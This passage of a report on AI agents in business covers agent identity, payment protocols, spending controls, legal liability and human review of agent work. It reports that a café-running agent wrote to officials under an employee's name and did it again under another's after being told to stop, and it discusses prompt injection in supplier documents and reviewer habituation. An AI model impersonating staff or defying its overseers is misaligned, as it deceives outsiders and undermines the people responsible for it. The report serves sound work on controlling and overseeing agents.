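Chains that cross between companies are harder still. According to South, OAuth works well for agents within a single trust domain (a group of systems that rely on the same authority to identify users) but may fall short between domains. If the helper belongs to a supplier, the supplier's server has the helper's permissions but not the coordinator's. It can't calculate the intersection of the two unless the first company sends the coordinator's permissions in a form the server can read and trust.

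Cancelling a token doesn't automatically cancel a token issued in exchange for it either, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the two. If an administrator cancels Maria's token at noon, the helper's token stays valid until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on. This hardly matters with one-minute tokens, but a helper with a day-long token could keep working all afternoon.

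People who write these standards acknowledge the gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing standard lets a token list earlier actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking that list over successive exchanges. The paper, by four engineers at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefonica and Aryaka, proposes six formats that differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether anyone can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that different kinds of token also have no consistent way to represent the acting agent or indicate what type of actor it is.

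### Settled standards and proposals

A company that buys "standards-based" agent identity today could be getting anything from a long-established protocol to one engineer's draft.

| Component | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access without sharing a password | Settled |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Trading one token for another, with the actor named | Settled since January 2020 |
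| SPIFFE | Cryptographic identities for running programs | Established framework |
| SCIM | Creating, updating and removing accounts across systems | Established |
| OAuth 2.1 | Revision of OAuth that MCP follows | Draft, though already in use |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying the limits of a task along a chain of calls | Emerging |
| WIMSE | Identities for programs that work across several systems | Emerging |
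| Verifiable actor chains, actor profile | Common rules for recording and checking who delegated to whom | Individual proposals |

Token Exchange has the formal grade of "Proposed Standard" from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. Despite the word "Proposed", the document has gone through public review and has the organization's approval. The two proposals in the last row are Internet-Drafts, which engineers can submit without that approval and which expire unless someone renews them. The April version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November 2026, and the June version of the actor-chain draft expires on 17 December.

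The established components are therefore enough to give an agent its own identity and a short-lived token with narrow permissions inside one company. Most of the missing components are those needed to enforce limits across several agents or between companies.

NIST has started work on how to combine the components but has not settled the matter. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project in which NIST would build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide. It is a draft concept paper, not guidance, and was open for public comment until 2 April. It lists standards the project might use, including MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM.

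Booth and colleagues asked how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what those will be. They also asked whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how an agent could prove it is authorized to take a particular action. Another open question was how to handle combined information, since an employee who may open ten records separately might not be allowed to see the answer an agent compiles from all ten. The proposed project covers agents inside organizations but not external agents from untrusted sources, so at first it would not help a company that receives requests from a stranger's agent.

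NIST based its August post on the comments and on discussions with companies. Besides shared logins and long-lived keys, the post lists excessive permissions, agents that run under employees' local accounts, and too much reliance on human approval. The post is good evidence that these mistakes recur, but it gives no counts to show how common each one is. Most of them are decades old. A company that already gives its staff and programs far more access than they need will probably do the same with its agents, whatever new standards appear.

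NIST is skeptical that approval requests can make up for weak permissions, since people soon stop reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending repeated sign-in prompts until a tired user approves one. An agent could also ask for a user's password through MCP's feature for requesting missing details, and the company would be back to borrowed logins. The protocol's documentation warns developers not to request sensitive information this way.

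### The Stockholm café and BankID

Even a company that manages its agents' identities perfectly cannot make outsiders accept them. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, put an AI agent named Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Many dealings with Swedish businesses and authorities require BankID, an electronic identity that the country's banks designed. ZignSec's *BankID SE*, documentation from a company that sells identity checks, says that BankID links a personal certificate to an individual's identity number and that the user unlocks it with a code. Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024) reported that adult Swedes use BankID more than twice a day on average, for everything from tax returns to bus tickets.

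An AI agent has no personal identity number, so it can't have a BankID. Andon Labs' agent could still deal with services that didn't need one. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, by the programmer Willison (2026), quotes Andon Labs' account that the agent got an outdoor seating permit through a police website that "didn't require BankID". Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the agent also set up electricity and internet contracts and secured a food-handling permit.

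The barrier has little to do with the agent's ability. Its first application for the seating permit included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back for revision. The agent could submit this poor application because the service didn't check identity. A service that required BankID would have stopped even a flawless one at the login page. Monperrus, in *BankID digital exclusion*, notes that people who work in Sweden without being resident can't get a BankID either, however capable they are. In April 2026 the café's agent ran on Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), but a more capable model would also lack an identity number.

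An employee could use their own BankID to sign what the agent has prepared. This keeps a person responsible, and it works as a check if the employee reads the document first. If the employee instead lets the agent use the BankID freely, the agent is again working through a borrowed login. The consequences are more serious this time, because recipients treat a BankID signature as final and can carry out a transaction immediately.

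Email has no comparable check on who is writing. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café's agent wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under another colleague's name.

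## How an agent spends money and changes the books

Once a company's systems accept an agent's credentials, the agent may be able to spend the company's money. The agreement to buy often matters more than the payment, because it usually obliges the company to pay and comes well before any money leaves its bank account.

### From request to payment

Suppose a warehouse manager needs ten label printers at $190 each and sends a request to the person who controls the budget. Someone in purchasing picks a supplier and sends it an order for $1,900. When the printers arrive, the warehouse records the delivery. The supplier then sends an invoice, and accounting software compares it with the order and the delivery record, as Ford's clerks once did by hand. If all three match, the software or a clerk posts the invoice, which adds $1,900 to the company's equipment and $1,900 to what it owes suppliers.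 Paying the invoice later clears the debt and reduces the bank balance by $1,900.

| Step | What software already did | What an agent can add | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Sent a form to an approver | Read a request in ordinary language and ask for missing details | Not bound |
| Order | Reordered stock at a set level, sent orders in fixed formats | Find suppliers, review contract terms, order through a website | Usually bound once the supplier accepts |
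| Receipt | Recorded deliveries from barcode scans | Read delivery notes and chase missing items | Keeping the goods can cost the company its right to reject them |
| Invoice match | Compared quantities, prices and part numbers | Match an invoice that describes the goods differently from the order | Already owes the price if the goods are as ordered |
| Ledger entry | Posted entries by fixed rules | Choose accounts for unfamiliar items | The entry records the debt but doesn't create it |
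| Payment | Paid approved invoices on the due date | Choose a payment method and start the payment | Debt paid |

Agents help most with steps that involve reading and comparing text. In April 2026, for instance, Ramp (2026) launched agents that sort employees' purchase requests, find suppliers, review contract terms and run compliance checks.

A contract usually forms when the supplier accepts the order, by confirming it or by shipping the goods. If the supplier has already made a firm offer, sending the order is enough. Most US states have a statute that allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An agent can therefore bind its company by clicking "I agree" on a subscription page, without changing anything in the accounting system.

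This is why bookkeeping mistakes and buying mistakes have different consequences. If an agent records the $1,900 invoice for ten printers as $19,000, the books are wrong but the company still owes $1,900. If the agent orders 100 printers instead of ten, the company may owe $19,000 even though its books are accurate.

Buying by card moves the review to after the purchase. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, Ramp's card software then asks the employee for the receipt, matches it to the charge, checks the expense against company policy and assigns accounting fields. The finance team reviews the exceptions before the transaction reaches the books. This review keeps the ledger accurate but cannot stop the purchase.

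### Ways for an agent to pay

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a company card with limits. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate among the firms that offer one. Stripe's developer guide, *Issuing for agents*, shows how to restrict a card to certain kinds of business, so that, for example, an agent that books travel can pay airlines and hotels but not restaurants. Ramp ties each card to a single agent and a single transaction. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, a person has to create Mercury's card, and the agent cannot raise its own limit.

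An approved card payment proves only that the charge was within the card's limits. The card issuer normally sees the seller and the amount but not the items bought, so it can't tell whether the company wanted them. PYMNTS cites Ramp's finding that spending outside company policy fell 62% over two years at companies that used agents for expense management. This is weak evidence about how well agents shop, which is a different task.

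Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a record of what the buyer wanted. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, it uses two signed mandates, a checkout mandate for what to buy and a payment mandate for how to pay. Both start out "open", which means they set conditions but don't specify an exact purchase. For the printers, the open mandates might allow ten label printers at up to $200 each and a payment of up to $2,000 from a named card. Once the agent has found a seller, both mandates become "closed" and fix the exact purchase, in this case ten printers for $1,900. Anyone who later checks the signatures can see whether the purchase met the conditions.

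The mandates do not prove that the agent chose sensibly, and someone who manipulates how the agent interprets its task can still obtain a valid signature. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer. According to the FIDO Alliance, a working group led by Mastercard and Visa is still developing the specifications, starting from contributions by Google and Mastercard.

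In September 2025, OpenAI and Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT through a feature called Instant Checkout. When the buyer confirmed a purchase, Stripe issued a payment token in place of the card details. OpenAI said the token worked only for a specific seller and amount. The token therefore proved that the buyer had agreed to pay that seller that amount.

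In March 2026, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that sellers would use their own checkouts because Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. Forrester, a research firm, attributed the decision to poor performance. The protocol now mainly supplies ChatGPT with sellers' product listings.

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with a wallet that works at sellers' existing checkouts. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a product built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, available at first to some US subscribers. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number only after this approval. OpenAI expects that users will eventually be able to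 approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. For now a person must approve every purchase, so the wallet is of little use to a company that wants an agent to buy supplies overnight.

The card networks' own schemes are further along. Visa has let agents make live purchases across Europe with more than 30 card issuers, according to The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe*. Each purchase is linked to a verified user and their instruction, and sellers can tell recognized agents from other automated traffic. On 18 November Visa extended its testing program to sellers and payment processors, with more than 140 participants.

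Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, is probably the closest fit for companies. A business issues credentials to its agents and sets permitted purchases and spending limits, which the system enforces when an agent pays. The seller can see which business the agent represents. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports a completed pilot in Singapore, in which an agent bought digital services, and a live consumer purchase of a cup of coffee, which left a signed record of what the customer had authorized.

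Mastercard's chief executive told investors that agent purchases were growing every week but were not yet significant overall, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Mastercard does not support one-time virtual card numbers for agent purchases and is backing tokens that let both the seller and the card issuer know an agent is buying. The two approaches already overlap, since The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* describes a virtual company card with Mastercard's agent certification.

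The last route, x402, builds payment into an ordinary web request. An agent requests data from a website, and the site returns a price with the web status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment, usually in a digital token tied to the US dollar, and repeats the request with the signature attached. A service called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions), and the site returns the data. No one needs an account or an invoice, so the method suits purchases as small as ten cents.

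In August 2026 the x402 website showed 75.4 million transactions worth $24.2 million over 30 days, an average of about 32 cents. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) reports those figures and examines a non-random sample of 1,193 recent transactions that fitted the payment pattern. The median was 10 cents, the largest was $25, and one recipient accounted for 61% of the transactions. The blockchain shows that a payment went from one address to another, but not whether an AI agent sent it, whether a company authorized it or whether the seller delivered anything. The transaction count is therefore a poor measure of how much business agents do.

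| Route | What it proves | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company card | The charge was within the card's limits | On sale to businesses |
| AP2 mandates | What the buyer authorized and whether the purchase fits | Specifications still in development |
| OpenAI–Stripe protocol | The buyer approved an amount for a particular seller | Mainly product listings since March |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user approved these items, this total and this card | Live for some US subscribers |
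| Visa and Mastercard schemes | Which user or business the agent represents and what it may buy | Live consumer purchases; business use at an early stage |
| x402 | A payment moved between two addresses | Live, mostly for very small sums |

Sellers can also restrict or block shopping agents. The Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that Walmart announced separate profiles for customers' agents in October, with spending limits such as $50 or $200, and reserved the right to ask for approval even for purchases within those limits. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent.

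### Five orders of $1,900

An agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out. Suppose the agent that ordered the printers has a limit of $2,000 per order. Over two weeks it gets similar requests from four other warehouses, so it places five $1,900 orders with the same supplier. Each order is within the limit, but together they come to $9,500.

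The company might also have a $6,000 monthly budget and a $5,000 cap on commitments to any one supplier. Each column below shows what one control would do on its own.

| Order | Total if nothing stops it | $2,000 per order | $6,000 per month | $5,000 committed per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,900 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Second | $3,800 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Third | $5,700 | Allows | Allows | Stops |
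| Fourth | $7,600 | Allows | Stops | Stops |
| Fifth | $9,500 | Allows | Stops | Stops |

The order limit would have blocked a single order for 50 printers, but it allows the same 50 printers in five equal orders. The monthly budget blocks the fourth order only if it counts orders when the agent places them. If it counts payments, and the supplier allows 30 days to pay, the budget will show no spending while all five orders go out. A budget that resets each calendar month would also allow all five if the agent placed three on 30 November ($5,700) and two on 1 December ($3,800). Stripe lets companies set card limits over a rolling period, which would prevent this for card charges.

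A check on commitments has to keep its own running total of them, because the ledger usually doesn't show an order until the goods arrive. Many government bodies already track commitments by setting money aside when they place an order, which is called encumbrance accounting. For agents, the software should reserve the money before it releases the order. Otherwise five copies of the agent could check the total at once, each find nothing committed, and all place orders. The total also has to cover every agent and employee who can buy, not just one card.

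The controls differ more if the $1,900 is the first monthly fee on a one-year software contract. Each order then commits the company to $22,800. The order limit still allows all five, for a total of $114,000. The monthly budget stops the fourth order, after the company has committed to $68,400. The commitment check stops the first, provided it uses the full contract value and not just the first charge. A person or an agent must therefore read the terms before buying.

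Some commitments have no obvious dollar value. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, gives the example of ten permitted purchases that together make a company dependent on one supplier or spread sensitive data across several services. It also points out that an attacker blocked from making one large purchase may get the same result from many small ones. Ramp (2026) describes limits on how often an agent may pay the same recipient, which would catch some of these patterns. Such a limit will also stop legitimate orders, since five warehouses may need 50 printers. It is therefore better used to trigger human review than to refuse payments automatically.

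### The model proposes and other software authorizes

A spending limit written in the agent's instructions, such as "never spend more than $2,000", may not hold, because the model might misread it or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a supplier's document. Gong and colleagues at University College London therefore propose a design in which the model cannot carry out transactions.

The model fills in a structured proposal with the action, amount, recipient, payment route and the authority it is acting under. A separate program with fixed rules compares the proposal with the company's current policy, the agent's registered identity, the state of the accounts and any human approvals. It returns either a signed, single-use token or a refusal with a reason code. The model can explain why the purchase is a good idea, but the explanation does not affect the outcome.

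The payment software then carries out the proposal only if four conditions hold:

Execute(I, t) ⇔ Verify(τ) ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n)

Here, I is the proposal, t is the time and τ is the token. The first condition is that the signature is genuine. The second is that the token matches h(I), a digital fingerprint that changes if any detail of the proposal changes. The third is that the token has not expired. The fourth is that nobody has yet used n, a number unique to that token.

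Suppose the program approves $1,900 for the printer supplier, and a fault or an attacker then changes the bank account number. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the payment software rejects the payment. If the original payment arrives twice, the software rejects the second copy because the first has already used up the single-use number.

Gong and colleagues tested the design on 12 scenarios in each of four areas: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Of the 48 scenarios, 36 were attacks, such as an excessive amount, a missing approval or a substituted recipient. An agent with direct access to payments let all 36 attacks through. A second version checked company rules in the same software that ran the agent. It stopped excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired authority and missing approvals, but let through the other 20 attacks, which included injected instructions,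 repeated payments and changes made after the check. The separated design stopped all 36 attacks. All three versions accepted the eight legitimate transactions.

These results show that the code works as its designers intended, but they don't measure how often attacks would succeed in a real company. The tests used no live AI model, and the team wrote the scenarios and all three versions. A score of zero was expected, because a program that compares fingerprints will reject every altered one. The team did not test stolen keys, a compromised control program or simultaneous requests.

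The nine kinds of attack didn't include a series of individually permitted purchases, either. The printer orders would get through this design too, unless the company wrote a rule limiting their total. The design allows such a rule, because the control program can check the current state of the accounts. But somebody has to think of the rule first, and the program will strictly enforce it even if it is badly chosen.

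In the last four cases, the payment went through but the seller never delivered. The two simpler versions marked these transactions as complete, while the separated design kept them open and recorded who could write off the loss. Companies that let agents pay before delivery, as most online purchases require, would need something similar.

### Controlling money and owning it

An agent with a company card controls the company's money, but the company owns whatever the agent buys and owes any resulting debt. An AI system can't own or owe anything because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, no legal system has yet made one a legal person.

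An AI system also cannot easily get around this by forming a company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an imaginary system that runs a business for the firm behind it. Under existing rules, the system could not set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it. The firm behind the system would take the profits whether the law treated the system as an asset or an agent.

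If an agent misuses a card, the company can ask the issuer to cancel it. But if the agent holds the only key to a blockchain account, the company may be unable to move the money, even though it still owns it. It is safer for the company to keep a second key or put only small sums in the account.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form that would make the separation of control from ownership official. AI systems would run their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and people listed in a registry would own it. The A-corp would hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. As with an ordinary corporation, the owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

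When someone set up an A-corp, an AI manager would receive a secret digital key. It could use the key to issue other agents tokens with narrower powers, such as buying goods up to $100. A seller would check the token against a public registry before accepting an order. Any act with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not disown a purchase by claiming a subordinate agent had exceeded its instructions. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require registration for AI agents that take significant public actions, since people who want anonymity would not register voluntarily.

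A-corps are meant to link every action by an agent to a human owner, and to give the law something to penalize when no person could have prevented the harm. The argument is that agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so an agent that controls an A-corp has a reason to avoid fines and to delegate only to agents that share its goals. A-corps with poor internal controls would lose their assets and disappear.

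Critics of legal status for AI doubt that the law could meaningfully punish it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that AI systems have no bodies or feelings through which a penalty could work. Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty can work without feelings if it obstructs the agent's goals. That may be true of a capable agent with stable goals, but no one has tested it on an actual A-corp. The argument from selection is weaker, because a badly run A-corp could harm many customers before it went bankrupt. The owner could also empty the A-corp by paying out its assets as dividends, which would weaken the agent's reason to protect them. The proposal acknowledges this and suggests that owners might find it worthwhile to let successful agents spend some of the money on their own goals.

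People might also use such entities to escape responsibility. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that human actors could "hide behind synthetic fronts" and argues that AI systems don't need legal personality to trade, since they already do so on people's behalf. A registry of owners would help with hidden ownership, but not with A-corps that have too little money to cover the damage they cause. If an A-corp with $5,000 causes $100,000 of damage, limited liability leaves most of the loss with the victim, unless a court makes the owners pay. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept broader liability for owners if experience showed a need for it.

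A-corps might also accumulate a large share of the economy, or behave well only until they were powerful enough to misbehave. The proposal's answer is that governments could tax them, confiscate their assets and bar them from critical industries, which assumes that governments would act in time. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) raises the opposite objection. It argues that treating an actor as property is a category error, so an AI system should be able to have legal standing without an owner.

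No jurisdiction has A-corps. The closest existing laws, in Wyoming and Tennessee, recognize organizations governed partly by software. A company that only wants to cap its losses could put the agent's budget in an ordinary subsidiary with human managers, though suppliers might then ask the parent company for a guarantee.

### Who bears the loss

At present, the loss from an agent's mistaken purchase usually falls first on the company that deployed it. If the agent orders 100 printers instead of ten, a supplier with no reason to suspect a mistake can generally hold the company to the order. Courts have applied much the same principle to human representatives. An outsider normally doesn't have to investigate a representative's authority unless something looks wrong. The company can't use the agent's $2,000 limit as a defense if the supplier never knew about it. An A-corp's public registry would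 change this by letting the supplier see the limit before accepting the order.

If a payment goes to the wrong account, the recipient usually has no right to keep the money. The company can demand it back, but it has to find the recipient before the money is gone. The bank normally isn't responsible if it carried out a properly authorized instruction. If a thief used stolen credentials, who bears the loss depends on the country, the bank's contract and the security procedures. Companies often have less protection than consumers. For example, the US rules that limit consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers do not cover business accounts.

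The payment method affects how likely a buyer is to get the money back. Card buyers can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were defective, and The Paypers reports that ChatGPT Wallet preserves these rights for eligible purchases. A buyer who ordered the wrong thing has a weaker case if the seller delivered what the order described. A blockchain payment has no card issuer to reverse it, so a refund depends on the recipient, which hardly matters for a ten-cent request but would for a $1,900 order.

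Signed mandates help establish what happened. If a seller charges $2,400 on a mandate for $1,900, the record shows that the charge was wrong. If the agent chose unsuitable printers but met every condition in the mandate, the same record will be evidence against the company. Kaushik expects such evidence to make disputes easier to resolve, but it does not establish who should pay when the agent followed its mandate and the result was still bad. Thoughtworks says the answer may vary by country. It notes that the International Monetary Fund has raised liability as a concern and that regulators have no settled rules yet.

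A company that has paid out money because its agent missed an error might try to recover it from the agent's maker. It would probably have to show that the software was defective or didn't meet the terms of the contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the maker owes. A bookkeeper who misses the same error can lose their job, but usually doesn't have to repay the company either.

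## How decisions are handed to an agent

A company that deploys an agent usually bears the loss when the agent chooses badly, so it has to decide beforehand which choices the agent may make alone. Most companies already have such rules for their staff. A clerk may approve expenses up to a certain amount, a department head may sign larger contracts, and only the board may sell a subsidiary. Employees use common sense where these rules are incomplete, but someone has to write out the missing details before software can enforce the rules.

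### From a company rule to a software check

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) uses an example from earlier research on company policies, in which a treasurer may pay invoices but needs the department head's consent above $500. A new employee could follow that rule after hearing it once, but software needs rules that specify whether the $500 includes tax, which department ordered the goods, who currently heads it, and who stands in when that person is on holiday. It also needs a definition of consent, such as an approval entered in the accounting system for the specific invoice and amount. A "sure, go ahead" in a chat channel shouldn't count, because the software can't determine which invoice it refers to.

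The software releases the payment if the total is $500 or less, or if it finds a matching consent. Otherwise it holds the invoice and asks the department head. This is an escalation, which means handing a case to a person because it falls outside the agent's authority. Like other payment controls, this check runs outside the AI model.

Other rules are hard to turn into software checks. "Ask if an invoice looks unusual" leaves the model to judge what counts as unusual. A company can replace part of that instruction with conditions that software can test, such as a price more than 10% above the last order or a new bank account number. The rest still depends on the agent noticing a problem, and an agent that misreads an invoice may also miss what is unusual about it.

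Written rules can also differ from what people do. For example, the department head may have told the treasurer years ago not to bother her with anything under $2,000. An agent that follows the written policy will then hold a $1,200 invoice that the treasurer would have paid at once. If the agent imitates past payments instead, it will break the policy. Shariff proposes a score for the gap between documented and practiced authority, based on decision logs, maps of who consults whom, and interviews, but the method is untested. A company can at least ask the department head which limit she wants before it programs the agent.

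### A written authorization

The World Economic Forum's May 2026 guide, written with the consulting firm Capgemini, proposes a standard form for these rules, called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile has no legal force. It is based on workshops and interviews rather than a comparison of companies with and without such a profile, and the Forum expects to revise it.

Each profile covers one agent in one workflow, so a company that used the same agent for invoices and travel bookings would write two. The seven sections record:

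- A: the agent's job and its limits
- B: the systems, data, users and countries involved
- C: what the agent may decide and do
- D: how software enforces those limits
- E: the test results it needs before release and before any increase in authority
- F: monitoring, incidents and changes
- G: approvals and dates for review

Section C lists which actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited. For any action with serious consequences, it also records why the action is serious, whether anyone can reverse it, who must approve it and where a disputed case goes. The invented entries below show how part of section C might look for an agent that handles invoices.

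| Action | Class | Limit or condition | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders, deliveries and invoices | Permitted | Purchasing records only | Not if the data leaks |
| Post an invoice that matches its order | Permitted | Up to $500, supplier known for a year | Yes, with a correcting entry |
| Post a larger or mismatched invoice | Conditional | Payables manager approves | Yes, with a correcting entry |
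| Accept a supplier's price increase | Conditional | Department head approves | Only if the supplier agrees |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Prohibited | Two employees do it after phoning the supplier | Often not, once a payment has gone out |
| Raise its own limits | Prohibited | Risk owner decides | Yes, but earlier decisions stand |

Every limit in section C needs a matching control in section D. If the accounting system can't enforce the $500 cap, the company has to add a check, withdraw the permission or have a person do the posting. The World Economic Forum also wants engineers to test, before the agent goes live, that they can pause it and revoke its access. In high-volume work, fixed rules in software can approve actions instead of a person, but no critical limit should depend only on another AI system.

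Besides rules, the profile names a deployment owner who answers for the agent's results, a risk owner who approves its authority, and an operations owner who is on call to intervene. The company should decide in advance what happens if the risk and operations owners disagree. Escalations also need time limits, because an agent can produce requests faster than people answer them. A cautious design would pass an unanswered request to a deputy and keep the invoice on hold in the meantime, even if this incurs a late fee.

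An agent starts with narrow authority and gets more by passing what the guide calls promotion gates. A gate might raise the $500 limit to $1,000 after a run of correct postings. The run has to be long to be good evidence of reliability, because an agent with a true error rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of posting 300 invoices in a row without a mistake. A perfect record on small invoices is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle large ones, which tend to have more complicated terms.

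### When a human check pays for itself

Conditional actions cost staff time, so a company has to choose which ones deserve it. Suppose the agent gets a share q of its decisions wrong, and an error that nobody catches costs L on average. Without review, the expected loss per decision is qL. A review costs r, and the reviewer misses a share m of the errors, so the expected cost with review is qLm + r. Review pays when

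qL > qLm + r, which is the same as qL(1 − m) > r.

The left side of the second version is the loss that the review prevents. The following numbers are illustrative. If a review takes five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, r = $5. If the reviewer misses 30% of errors and the agent is wrong 2% of the time, review saves money when an error would cost more than 5 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $357. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, that threshold rises to about $714.

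L is the cost of the mistake, which can be very different from the invoice amount. A $10,000 invoice posted to the wrong ledger account might cost $40 to correct, while a $600 payment to a fraudster may cost the full $600.

| Agent's error rate | Reviewer misses 30% | Reviewer misses 60% | Reviewer misses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $357 | $625 | $1,250 |
| 1% | $714 | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| 0.5% | $1,429 | $2,500 | $5,000 |

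The break-even loss rises down the table, as agents improve, and from left to right, as reviewers tire. Both changes make review less worthwhile, but only the first lowers the company's costs. Suppose an error costs $500. With a 2% error rate and an attentive reviewer, the expected cost per decision is $8 with review and $10 without, so the company should review. If the error rate falls to 1%, the company can drop the review and its expected cost falls to $5. If instead the reviewer tires and misses 60% of errors, the cost with review rises to $11. Dropping the review would then save $1 per decision, but every error would get through and the company would still pay $2 more than it did with an attentive reviewer, so it would do better to fix the reviewing.

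The two changes probably also reinforce each other. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day sees about one error a day if the agent's error rate is 2%, and about one every four days if it is 0.5%. People tend to watch less closely for things they seldom see, so the reviewer may get worse at catching errors as the agent improves.

The formula leaves out the fact that reviewers sometimes reject correct work, so review is slightly less attractive than it appears in the table. Two other omissions matter more, and both can lead a company to drop a check it needs.

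### Rare losses and repeated errors

Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $100 each and the last costs $100,000. The average loss is $1,099, so with a 1% error rate and an attentive reviewer, each review prevents about $7.70 of loss, more than its $5 cost. But the company has to estimate the average, L, from past errors. If it has 40 to look at, there is a 67% chance that none of them cost $100,000. In that case it will set L at $100, conclude that each review prevents only 70 cents of loss, and stop reviewing. An average is also the wrong measure for a loss that would bankrupt the company. Decisions that could cause such a loss need a check regardless of the formula's result, and the World Economic Forum also recommends concentrating human review on the most consequential actions.

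The formula also treats each decision separately, whereas an agent can repeat one error many times. At a 1% error rate, an agent that handles 10,000 invoices a year averages 100 errors a year. If the errors are unrelated, almost every year will have between 70 and 130. If they come in runs of 500, say because an updated model misreads a common invoice format, the average is the same but a run occurs about once in five years. The company may well see several years without errors first, when review looks like a waste of money.

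When errors come in runs, catching the first one is worth much more than L, because the company can stop the agent and go back through the rest of the batch. This is a reason to keep checking a small random sample even where individual reviews cost more than they are expected to save. Missing the first error can likewise cost much more than L, because a reviewer who accepts the first misread invoice will probably accept the next 499.

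Using another AI agent as the reviewer cuts r to almost nothing. At ten cents a review, the break-even loss in the first example drops from $357 to about $7. Three reviewers that each miss 30% of errors independently would together miss under 3%, but they could miss close to 30% if they all run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) found, in simulations and recorded agent runs, that arrangements copied from human teams often did worse when they added deliberation among agents with correlated errors. A second agent is more useful if it uses a different model or checks different evidence, such as the delivery record instead of the invoice.

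### What happens to reviewers

Code review on GitHub provides unusually detailed records of how people's review of AI work changes over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share requesting changes halved to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

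Better code could explain some of the rise in approvals, since the agents received updates during the period and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality. Approvals of human-written code fell in the same projects, which rules out a general drop in reviewers' standards but would also be expected if only the agents had improved. The stronger evidence for habituation is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, since improved code should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Even at the end, reviewers approved well under half of the agents' submissions, so most of them were not approving code automatically.

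Time is an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions sat in longer queues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. These signs are useful because review can weaken well before anything visibly goes wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers come to trust the output, stop forming their own view of the task and eventually lose the skill to judge it.

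Sending more cases to a tired reviewer can make oversight worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain workload and then declines. The safest policy sent the reviewer many risky actions but not all of them, because routine requests used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. This result follows from the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure in people. Still, it shows how the break-even formula misleads when a company treats m as fixed, since each extra review can raise m for all the others.

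Companies can rotate reviewers, choose reviewers who know the subject, and stop rewarding them for the number of cases they clear. The last change is probably the hardest, because most companies buy agents to clear more cases.

### Authority that rises and falls with the evidence

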